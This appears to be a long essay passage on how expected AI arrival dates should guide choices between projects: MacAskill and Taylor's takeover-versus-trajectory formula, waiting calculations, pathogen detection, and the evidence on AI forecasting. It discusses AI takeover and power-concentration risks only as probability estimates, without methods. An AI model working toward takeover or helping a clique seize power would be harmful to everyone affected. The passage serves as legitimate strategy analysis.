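They separate two ways of affecting the long-term future. *Takeover impact* comes from making an AI takeover less likely. *Trajectory impact* comes from improving the future that follows if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a coup that relies on AI. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula for the total gain if AI arrives at a given date:

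gain = (*P*x − *P*b) × *K*b + *P*x × (*K*x − *K*b)

*P* is the chance of avoiding takeover. *K* is the value of the future without takeover, on a scale where 0 is the value of a future under AI takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. The letter b marks what happens by default, and x marks what happens if people make the best use of their resources. The first half of the formula is takeover impact, and the second half is trajectory impact.

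Suppose that by default *P* is 70% and *K* is 0.2. Raising *P* to 71% gains 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, while raising *K* to 0.21 gains 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. Preventing takeover therefore helps most at arrival dates when the future would be good without a takeover, and improving the future helps most at dates when takeover is unlikely.

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI companies might fully automate their own research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading US companies will very likely be responsible, progress will then be very fast, and governments will have adopted little AI and signed no binding agreements about it. If it happens by 2035, the US will probably still lead, though China might have overtaken it, and institutions will have had a decade to get used to AI. If it happens by 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation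 would probably be slower, so people might have time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour on the remaining problems.

The pair then estimate *K* for each date by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that no takeover happens and that everything in the rows above it has gone well. "Good enough values" means that enough people with power hold values that careful reflection would turn into very good ones. The fourth row covers people fixing their values too early, important ideas disappearing, and groups with different values failing to strike good bargains.

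| Probability (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
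| *K* as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |
| *K* recalculated from the rows above | 0.210 / 0.044 | 0.275 / 0.068 | 0.157 / 0.042 |

The first row comes from the 2027 estimates in Taylor's notes. She gives the US an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, and about a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it gains one. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. In her estimates for 2035, the coup risk in the US falls to 10%, but China's chance of a decisive lead triples. By 2045, she estimates that China's growing chance of leading cancels out the benefit of a safer, slower transition.

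On Taylor's published figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as if it arrives in 2027 (0.27 / 0.21). On MacAskill's, it is worth 1.54 times as much (0.068 / 0.044). Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have higher leverage in the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 points on MacAskill's.

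Taylor's published total for 2045 appears to be wrong, since the four factors multiply to 0.157 and the note gives 0.14. MacAskill's multiply to 0.042 instead of the published 0.043, which could be rounding. Taylor's error doesn't affect the ratios between 2027 and 2035, but the published ratio of 1.93 between 2035 and 2045 should be about 1.75. The year 2035 still comes out best for both.

A bigger worry is that most of the difference between the 2027 and 2035 scenarios comes from the two rows that are hardest to estimate, those on values and on reflection. Each raises the 2035 value by 10–14% on Taylor's figures and by over 20% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he feels particularly unsure about the row on reflection. In their summary, MacAskill and Taylor name extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value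 of the future in the 2027 scenario, but the row for it raises the 2035 value by only 5% on Taylor's figures and 8% on MacAskill's. Their explanation may still be partly right, because both expect milder concentrations of power to make good values rarer.

They acknowledge that this ranking is fragile, and that a slightly different model, or the same model on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Before the exercise, they thought the future would probably be worth more the later AI arrived, but afterwards they thought this was far from obvious. They consider the figures less important than the general point that the value of what survives matters as much as the reduction in risk.

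### Researchers and funders

To use the break-even ratios, a person has to know how much more takeover risk they could remove in one case than in the other. MacAskill and Taylor offer arguments about this but no estimate.

Resources grow with time. The effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on AI safety, has grown by about 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be between 2.6 and 9 times its present size after ten years, but at most about 1.6 times after two. Knowledge would grow as well. But governments and other donors would have had ten years to notice the problem, so the best opportunities might be gone and the remaining risk smaller.

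MacAskill and Taylor conclude that the dates a person should plan for depend on what they have to offer. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, there will be plenty of money and a shortage of people who understand the problem. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would remove at least 30–50% more risk in that case than in 2035, so these people should focus on early dates. A funder, however, can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years, because new organizations need time to form and new staff need training. With more time, it can build up gradually, and it may eventually be able to hire any number of AI workers without interviewing or training them. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that funders plan for dates around 2035.

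For trajectory impact they tentatively favour even later dates, such as 2045. They think takeover is less likely if AI arrives later, so the futures that people try to improve would be more likely to happen. They don't know whether improving those futures would be easier or harder by then. People would understand the problems better, but today's AI safety community has close ties to the leading companies and might have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

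Much of this agrees with Greenblatt and Levin, despite the note's title. They would all send an experienced researcher to work on early dates. They disagree more about money and work on the quality of the future. Ord granted in the interview with Wiblin that work for early dates is more concrete and more neglected. He objected to the blanket advice that people should take on only projects that pay off within a year or two.

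When MacAskill and Taylor wrote in January 2026, almost two years remained until the end of 2027. By mid-November, 13 months were left. Even a very good researcher who starts a new project now may have too little time to affect the 2027 scenario, so planning for "early" arrival has to include 2028 or 2029 as well, or rely on work already under way.

### What this means for the three projects

A patient whom the clinic tool helps in 2027 gains just as much whenever transformative AI arrives, so the arguments for giving early dates extra weight don't apply to her. If the team's only aim is to help patients, it can use the plain discount for early arrival to compare the clinic tool with the drug programme, and ignore leverage.

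Leverage does matter for the detection system, because it is meant to make a catastrophe less likely, and it also affects which version to build. Suppose a health agency already sequences sewage from a dozen cities. A researcher who knows the data could adapt an existing model to flag suspicious organisms and have it running in 2027. This suits someone who can start today, because it mostly needs skill. A new network of sampling sites wouldn't operate until 2029, but it would cover places that nobody monitors now. This suits a funder, who has the money and patience it needs.

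Levin's weights allow a rough estimate of how much the delay matters. A network that starts in 2029 misses the first period and keeps 56% of the total weight, so to match the quick software overall, it would have to do almost 1.8 times as much good in the periods that both cover. With the multipliers 2, 1, 1 and 1/2, the figure is about 1.5, and with no adjustment for leverage, it is about 1.2. These ratios assume that defence against pandemics matters most at the same time as decisions about AI, which is a guess, since a dangerous pathogen could appear well before or after those decisions.

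In their table, MacAskill and Taylor put the chance of war, pandemics and similar catastrophes at 1.5–3% in the 2027 scenario and 4.5–5% in the 2045 one, partly because people would have more years in which to misuse AI. On those figures, a detection system has more risk to reduce if AI arrives late, which is a reason to care about the later periods. The percentages cover only events bad enough to damage the long-term future, so they leave out most deaths from pandemics that civilisation survives.

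A reader who replied to Delaney wanted a table roughly rating particular projects at different arrival dates, rather than general considerations. Any project that rated well at every date would be a strong choice for someone very unsure when AI will arrive. The table below rates the projects discussed here. Each rating is a rough judgement of how much good a project would do by the time AI arrives, compared with the same project at other dates. The ratings don't account for how likely each date is.

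| Project | AI arrives before 2029 | AI arrives 2029–2036 | AI arrives after 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software for existing sites | High: in use within a year, and few others are working on it | Medium: other groups will probably have similar software | Low: health agencies will probably have replaced it |
| New sampling network | Low: not yet running | High: running, and still hard to copy | Medium: governments may have built their own |
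| Clinic tool | Low: one or two years of patients | Medium: up to ten years of patients | Medium: newer products will probably have replaced it |
| Drug programme | None | Low: ready only in 2036 | High: years of patients |

None of the four is strong in every column. The detection software and the network together come closest, and they also fit the argument about switching. The team of six could build the software first and expand to new sites if 2029 comes without transformative AI. If it started with the network, the team would have no results in the early years. But a team that wants the network by 2029 would have to start talks with health authorities now.

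## Whether starting now makes a difference

A team can take credit only for the time by which it brings a benefit forward. Suppose the clinic tool would prevent ten serious prescribing errors a month, and a large company would launch an equally good tool three months later. The team's work then prevents 30 errors:

benefit due to the team = benefit per month × counterfactual speed-up in months

Counting only the benefit that the team adds can change which project ranks first. The earlier comparison used invented benefits of 100 for the clinic tool, 150 for the detection system and 300 for the drug programme, all credited to the team. Suppose that each benefit is spread evenly over ten years of use, and that without the team somebody else would deliver the clinic tool six months later, the drug a year later and the detection system three years later. The team's contribution is then 5 for the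 clinic tool, 30 for the drug and 45 for the detection system, before any discount for the arrival of transformative AI.

These delays are invented too, and a team rarely knows the real ones. But it can find out who else is working on the problem, who would pay for a solution and what has stopped people so far. What a rival does after losing the race also matters. If the large company drops its clinic tool and builds something else that patients need, the team has indirectly helped those patients as well.

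### How a head start disappears

Companies tend to build valuable AI applications soon after they become possible, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, find it hard to imagine anyone speeding up an important one by decades. But money and skilled people take time to reach new opportunities. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the speed-up might be only a few weeks or months for obviously profitable or fashionable applications. It could be many months or even years for applications that earn little, are hard to imagine in advance, or face obstacles outside AI. These ranges are judgements and aren't based on data from past projects.

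Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes several ways a head start can shrink. One is *market substitution*. If a philanthropist funds a clinic tool, investors may decide not to fund a similar one, and total effort falls back to what it would have been without that money unless the philanthropist keeps paying.

Later AI may also *replicate the work with little effort*. Suppose the team spends 2027 labelling genetic sequences from sewage by hand, and an AI system in 2029 could do the same job in a week. After that, anyone could produce the labels, so the team should weigh the cost of labelling by hand against two years of benefit.

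The *foundations laid now may become obsolete*, as older translation software did when deep learning arrived. A team might write thousands of lines of code to correct one model's mistakes in reading laboratory results. The next model may not make those mistakes, or may not work with the code at all.

Some speed-ups are still worthwhile. Companies might take a year or two to catch up, and a team can choose work that those companies or their AI systems will be slow to copy. The appendices recommend applications that earn little money and work that needs human input or experiments on living things. A good dataset is also likely to outlast software written for one model. Sometimes the team may want competitors to follow it. If it shows that rural clinics will use and pay for a diagnostic tool, larger companies may enter a market they had ignored and help more patients.

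A brief speed-up can still be valuable if it comes at a crucial time. A detection system that starts six months early may find nothing in those six months, or it may catch the first cases of an epidemic. When AI is improving quickly, finishing a defence a few months sooner can also mean it is ready before the danger it guards against appears.

In the other case, the speed-up compounds. If the first clinics report which suggestions were wrong, the team can use those reports to improve the tool, attract more clinics and collect more reports. Its lead then lasts longer than the original six months. It will not last forever, since a rival may gain access to similar data, but it may last long enough to matter.

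### What companies leave undone

Companies have little reason to build things whose benefits they can't charge for. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives medical examples. A company that proves an unpatentable treatment works can't stop competitors from selling it. Checking other scientists' results helps everyone who relies on them, but few of those people will pay for it. Basic neuroscience may have no commercial use for years.

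The potential benefit is large. The essay cites a list by the global health funder Jacob Trefethen of medical technologies, such as tuberculosis vaccines for adults, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. He thinks people could build each of them, but probably won't within five years. If the estimate is right, getting all of them one year earlier would save about 3.6 million lives, though any single project would contribute only part of that.

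A weak market doesn't guarantee a large speed-up, however. If nobody is building a tuberculosis vaccine, the reason may be that there is no buyer or that the biology is hard, and a funder can fix only the first problem with money. The essay introduces a collection of projects chosen by two criteria: commercial incentives are unlikely to produce them, and people could finish them, or fully set them up, by 2030. A team could apply the same criteria.

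### Four ways to speed up an application

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose four levers, each suited to a different obstacle.

*Data and evaluation* help when models lack good examples of a task or a reliable way to score their answers. For the Institute for Progress collection, Maxwell Tabarrok proposed a database of a million peptides, short chains of amino acids, to train a model that finds new antibiotics. Ruxandra Teslo proposed opening the US Food and Drug Administration's records of failed drug projects to AI and small biotech firms. A test can be as useful as data because developers compete to score well on it. The detection team could publish a set of sewage samples with known organisms mixed in and see whose software finds them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that a prize for a better test may sometimes achieve more than collecting the data directly.

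*Scaffolding* is software around a model that gives it tools and a series of steps to follow. In the clinic tool, it might fetch a patient's kidney results, look up the safe dose and have a second model check the suggestion. Scaffolding is the fastest way for a small team to improve an application, but also the one a new model is most likely to make unnecessary. Building it still makes sense if clinics need the tool now, or if using it produces data that will improve later versions.

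The allocation of compute will matter more as AI takes over research, because whoever controls computing power can decide which problems get the most work. For instance, an AI company could reserve part of its capacity for work on tuberculosis vaccines. Fist and colleagues argue that universities lack the computing power and dedicated engineers that AI-driven research increasingly needs. They point to the nonprofit Arc Institute, which invested heavily in both and released Evo 2, a model that can identify disease-causing mutations in human genes. A funder can buy computing time, but a team of six can do little here beyond persuading others.

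*Non-AI barriers* can keep a finished application out of use. Doctors may not trust it, the interface may be too slow for a ten-minute appointment, or the hospital may have no rules for sharing patient data. Fist and colleagues expect the Food and Drug Administration's approval process to hold up new drugs for years. A funder who wants AI-designed drugs sooner could recruit trial sites before there is a molecule to test. Working on these barriers early looks especially useful to people who expect rapid AI progress, since better models will make code cheaper to write long before they speed up decisions by hospital committees.

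The best way to help a project depends on what is holding it back. The detection team, for example, would gain little from a better model if no airport had agreed to supply samples.

### When waiting finishes sooner

Starting early can also waste effort. Fist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. Verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive today, but better AI could suddenly make it affordable. They suggest tracking AI's progress to decide when to start, and meanwhile fixing the slow government purchasing rules that would delay the new software.

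A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose a job would take *W* months at today's speed, the speed of work doubles every *d* months, and a team keeps whatever speed it has when it starts. If it waits *s* months, it will finish at month

*s* + *W* × 2^(−*s*/*d*)

Waiting another month helps only if it shortens the job by more than a month. At first, each month of waiting shortens the job by about 0.69 × *W*/*d* months (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), so waiting helps only if *W* is greater than about 1.44*d*. A team with a shorter job should start at once. For longer jobs, the best wait is 1.44*d* × ln(*W*/(1.44*d*)) months, after which the work takes 1.44*d* months.

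If speed doubles every 12 months, the threshold is 17.3 months. A team with a 36-month job should wait about 12.7 months and then work for 17.3, finishing at about month 30 instead of month 36.

The reasoning comes from *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from December 1999 by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona. The paper assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so waiting to buy a computer saves time only if the calculation would take more than 26 months on a current one. A researcher with a 41-month calculation could do nothing for a year, buy a faster computer and finish about three months sooner than by starting immediately.

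Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied similar reasoning to spaceships, since a later, faster ship could overtake one that leaves today. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that, if growth continues at about 1.4% a year, travellers on a six-light-year journey should leave in about 635 years, when the trip would take 145 years. A civilisation may keep postponing its departure as long as it expects faster ships, which Kennedy called an incentive trap.

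### Why most projects should not wait

The calculation assumes that a team can't speed up once it has started. That is reasonable for a spaceship. Kennedy (2013) says that travellers' technology stays the same after they leave, while their supplies run down. But a software team can usually switch to a better model halfway through.

AI training shows why it matters whether a project can adopt improvements after it starts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that training a model for more than about nine months is inefficient, because a later start would benefit from better hardware and methods. But it also thinks developers can add new chips during training, so it puts less weight on the part of its earlier analysis, *The Longest Training Run*, that dealt with growing budgets. A reader commenting on that analysis pointed out that developers regularly save a model's progress and can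 resume after improving the method.

If the team gets the full benefit of each improvement as soon as it arrives, the job takes *d* × log₂(1 + *W*/(1.44*d*)) months, where *d* is the doubling time. The table uses a doubling time of 12 months.

| Length at today's speed | Start now, speed fixed | Best wait, speed fixed | Start now, speed rises during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Finish at month 12 | No wait | Finish at month 9 |
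| 36 months | Finish at month 36 | Wait 12.7 months, finish at month 30 | Finish at month 19.5 |
| 120 months | Finish at month 120 | Wait 33.5 months, finish at month 51 | Finish at month 36 |

When speed rises during the work, starting now always gives the earliest finish. A team that waited 12.7 months before starting the 36-month job would finish at about month 24.7, five months later than if it had started now, but it would pay for only 12 months of work instead of 19.5. Waiting could still make sense if the team had something better to do in the meantime, or if five months of benefit were worth less than seven and a half months of wages.

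Many steps also take a fixed amount of calendar time. Researchers running a trial have to find volunteers and follow them long enough to see whether they get better. A health authority may need to watch a new alarm system for a year before it trusts its warnings. If reaching agreements with sampling sites takes 24 months of a 36-month detection project, only the other 12 months of work can be sped up, which is below the threshold of 17.3 months.

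The team could also begin talks with airports now and leave the software until about month 20. By then, better tools would cut the programming from 12 months to just under four, so both parts would still be ready around month 24. But the team would have no early version to show the airports and little time to correct mistakes.

The expected improvement may not come. *Simulations* (2012), a physics paper on the same waiting argument, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If the team waits 12.7 months for a speed-up that doesn't happen, it finishes its 36-month job at about month 49. Kennedy also tells travellers not to delay in the hope of a sudden breakthrough, in a passage quoted on the blog Centauri Dreams.

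### How much AI speeds up real projects

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up work comes from software, where people adopted AI early and records are good. Even there, estimates vary widely.

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a larger one with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. METR reported in February 2026 that ten developers from the original experiment now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

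METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2. Speed and value differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a low-priority interactive dashboard. METR doubts even the lower figures, since developers in the early-2025 experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

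Company records show slower gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each developer got accepted, and the company came close to doubling it only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept growing with practice, but it hardly rose on old code. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company had also put no limit on AI spending, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound rather than an average.

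Productivity gains from AI shrink further before they reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that the full range of AI coding tools raised the number of code changes by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps didn't increase. The researchers attribute much of this shrinkage to work that people still do, such as checking code and launching products. In their model, even unlimited AI-written code would raise final output by only a finite amount.

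*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) puts the effect lower still. It estimates that AI writes 29% of US developers' Python functions but has raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Newer models may do better, but when Epoch AI tried six of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees.

These results suggest that a doubling time of 12 months is too short for most projects today. Workers in METR's survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months. They expected the multiplier to reach 2.5 by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 37 months. Under the fixed-speed calculation, waiting would help only with jobs longer than about 28 months at the first rate, or 54 months at the second.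 If software releases are the better measure, 30% growth from about four years of new tools implies a threshold of about 15 years.

METR's later study of Anthropic suggests that AI research itself may be speeding up faster. Someone who expects this speedup to spread quickly to other work has more reason to delay a long software project but less reason to delay a trial, because the trial would then account for a larger share of the remaining wait.

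### Handing unfinished work to later AI

A team may also start work it has no hope of finishing before much better AI arrives. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, defends this for theoretical research on AI safety, some of which might take people decades. He argues that such work is useful even if AI is unlikely to arrive late, because a future AI system can use an incomplete research programme to see what to work on and what people already understand. Without the programme, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which ideas to pursue.

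A reader, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that early arrival probably still makes such research about ten times less useful. Researchers would give up time they could spend on existing systems, and if their ideas are wrong, they might steer later AI in a bad direction. People who have spent years on a theory also have a motive to believe that someone will finish it.

The earlier formula for late benefits shows how much this disagreement matters. If the transition goes well and unfinished work keeps a tenth of its value, as Charbel-Raphaël estimates, a ten-year project keeps 63% of its value on Ord's curve instead of 59%, and 34% on Kokotajlo's March curve instead of 27%. Handing over the work therefore adds some value, but not enough to make up the difference for a project that was far behind. If unfinished work kept half its value, the project would keep about 80% on Ord's curve and 64% on Kokotajlo's.

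How much of the drug programme's value is kept depends on what exists when the team stops. Records of failed molecules would probably keep more of their value than a half-developed drug, and observations of patients might be worth the most. If the team starts following 500 patients in 2027, an AI system in 2031 will have four years of results on them. Starting in 2031 would delay those results until 2035.

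## Applications meant to reduce catastrophic risk

People who worry about catastrophe often conclude that the first applications to build are those that help society get through the arrival of transformative AI. Of the team's three projects, the pathogen-detection system fits best, because it could help stop an engineered pandemic.

### Protection before danger

In the early 2000s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, an approach known as *differential technological development*. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a profitable technology, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive.

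*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) proposes this as a principle for governments and others who shape innovation. Earlier efforts at responsible innovation had mostly tried to improve one technology at a time. Climate policy instead favours low-emission technologies that can replace more harmful ones, and the paper proposes using the same kind of interaction between technologies to reduce other risks.

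To follow the principle, people have to know which technologies will protect them and be able to influence how soon those technologies arrive. The first requirement is difficult because protective technologies can also be misused. For example, software that recognises dangerous genetic sequences has to contain information about what makes them dangerous.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, adds the political condition that defences should work without anyone having to trust whoever is in charge. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Where attack is easy, he argues, people either live with constant danger or hand power to a protector who may never give it back. Air filters in every building suit his programme better than an agency that watches every laboratory, even if both would prevent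 the same outbreak.

Buterin, a leading advocate of defensive technology, allows that it may not be enough if AI arrives soon. The objection he found most compelling, raised by AI safety researchers, is that people could build all these defences with fifty years to prepare, but would also have to slow down the dangerous work if AGI were three years away and superintelligence three years after that. In response, he would start with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

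### Three families of tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the most promising tools into three types. *Epistemic tools*, such as AI forecasters, automated fact-checkers and systems that help with hard moral questions, help people anticipate developments and judge them well. *Coordination tools* help groups reach agreements and keep them. *Risk-targeted tools* address a specific danger, for instance by automating safety research, protecting AI models from theft or screening for pathogens. The ways Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe of speeding up applications also apply to these tools.

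One argument for speeding up protective applications is that even a small speed-up may bring them into use before the danger they guard against. Suppose AI that can coach a novice through making a pandemic virus arrives in 24 months, and reliable screening of DNA orders is due three months later. Bringing the screening forward by four months would put it in place a month before the AI arrives. If the screening were due a year after the AI instead, the same speed-up would still leave eight months of danger.

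Nobody knows the size of the gap in advance. If the screening is equally likely to come at any time from 12 months early to 24 months late, a four-month speed-up has a 4 in 36 chance, or about 11%, of changing which comes first. It also shortens the expected period without protection from 8 months to about 5.6. These figures are invented, but the argument they illustrate does not depend on guessing the exact date correctly.

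Attackers have an advantage because a dangerous capability does harm as soon as one person misuses it, while screening protects people only after most DNA suppliers have adopted it. Even if a team finishes its screening software before the threat appears, the protection can still come too late if suppliers take two years to install it.

In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt proposed that around 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on such tools immediately. They thought the share could easily pass half once the tools became important. Builders can usually start without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous application often requires broad agreement. They can also work on many projects in parallel instead of competing for influence over a few political decisions. A good tool also directs far more AI labour than its makers could supply themselves. The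 30% figure is a judgement, not the result of a calculation, and it doesn't show which tools need more people.

### Who gets to coordinate

Several AI companies might race even if they would all prefer to slow down, because none trusts the others to stop. An AI negotiator could search thousands of possible deals for one that every company prefers to racing. It could read each company's confidential plans and reveal only whether such a deal exists. An AI inspector could then check that every company keeps the deal, without leaking what else it saw in the data centres. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for these tools with examples like these but report no trials.

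The same tools could also help people coordinate to do harm. Members of a group planning a coup struggle to trust one another too, and a confidential negotiator would help them as much as it helps the companies. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that some coordination tools could let small cliques gain power and hold on to it. They also worry about tools for making binding commitments. A country could use one to commit itself to carrying out a threat unless its rivals gave in, and the rivals might race to make such a commitment first. Humanity could also bind itself to choices before it was wise enough to make them.

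Buterin's political condition helps sort these cases. He likes Community Notes, which lets users of a social network write and rate corrections to each other's posts, and pol.is, a website for finding points of agreement in large groups. Both rely on many people taking part in public, so they would be of little use to a clique. A secret negotiator for a handful of powerful clients is much more dangerous. Its makers could refuse some clients or insist on publishing the agreements, but a competitor could sell a version without those limits. A small team that cannot control who gets its negotiator has a good reason to build a forecaster or a detection system instead.

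### From a working tool to a lower risk

A tool can perform well in technical tests and still prevent few disasters if people don't act on its output. Suppose an AI forecaster warns of 90% of dangerous outbreaks in time to stop them. The health agency reads half of the warnings and acts on a fifth of those it reads, and acting stops the outbreak half the time. The forecaster then prevents 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.5% of the outbreaks. If it warned of every outbreak, that would rise to 5%. If the agency instead acted on twice as many of the warnings it reads, it would rise to 9%.

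The table sets out what has to happen for four kinds of tool, counting detection and screening separately.

| Tool | What the tool has to do | What people have to do | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting | Give accurate probabilities on questions that matter to a decision | Read the forecast, trust it and choose differently | Decision-makers carry on as before |
| Automated safety research | Find methods that make AI safer, including AI more capable than today's | Judge correctly whether a model is safe, and hold it back if it isn't | People trust evidence that shares a hidden flaw |
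| Pathogen detection | Flag a dangerous organism while few people have it | Confirm the alarm and contain the outbreak | Health authorities act too late |
| Synthesis screening | Recognise an order for dangerous genetic material | Install the software everywhere and refuse such orders | Some suppliers don't screen |

### AI forecasting

AI forecasters are language models that search the news, collect data and estimate the probability of an event. Researchers often grade them with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 70% for an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

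According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on the benchmark ForecastBench as of October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A straight-line projection had AI matching superforecasters in about November 2026, but it seems to have done so sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

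That phrase means less than it seems to. For Cassi's system the test gave a *p*-value of 0.41, so two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least that large by chance about 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system the *p*-value was 0.14. A test can fail to find a difference because none exists or because it had too few questions to detect one. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it also has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions.

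In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although experiments have shown that teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but independent evidence supports its other complaint, that systems can copy market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows the systems the current price. A system that repeats this price is no help to a minister who can already look it up. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked every entrant with enough resolved market questions. Of these, 442 scored worse than the price they were shown, and none reliably beat it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters both came close.

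Live contests avoid some of these problems. Metaculus compared a team of top human forecasters with a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The humans led each time, by 9 to 20 points, and their lead was statistically significant in three of the four. Those bots ran on models that are now well out of date. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, against hundreds of entrants. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. The contests support the claim that AI matches good human forecasters on short-term questions, but they don't settle whether it beats the best teams.

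Jeffrey Liang, who won the Cup, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. General-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The Metaculus review similarly estimated that good extra software was worth around nine months of progress in the underlying models. A team trying to make forecasts more accurate in general should therefore expect to bring those gains forward by only months. There is also already plenty of money in this work, since hedge funds are the quickest buyers, according to one founder in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

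### The questions that matter for catastrophe

Someone deciding how to prevent a catastrophe might ask how requiring a licence for large AI training runs would change the chance of a takeover over the next ten years, but they rarely need to know next month's oil price. Astral Codex Ten lists four kinds of question on which nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters do well, and the licensing question belongs to all four.

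The question is *conditional* because it is about what happens if a government adopts the policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The question is also *causal*. Airports might install pathogen detection because they already expect outbreaks, so a correct forecast of more outbreaks at those airports would not mean that detection causes them. To study causal forecasting, the institute has AI systems forecast games of Freeciv, a free strategy game. Researchers can't rerun a real government's decision, but they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

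The question is also about AI progress, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. Earlier this summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would this year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. The question is also long-term, so researchers would have to wait a decade to score the answer, and nobody would be scoring it if the takeover happened.

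In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) reports a more encouraging result. She gave language models study plans that researchers had registered before they had results, and asked the models to predict how large the effects would be. She used only results that came out after the models' training data ended. The forecasts did much better than assuming no effect or copying the average effect from other papers, though these benchmarks are easy to beat. The models were forecasting causal effects, and a funder could use such forecasts to choose between two aid programmes. But forecasting the results of an economics study is very different from forecasting the effects of a policy that nobody has ever tried.

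### Getting anyone to use a forecast

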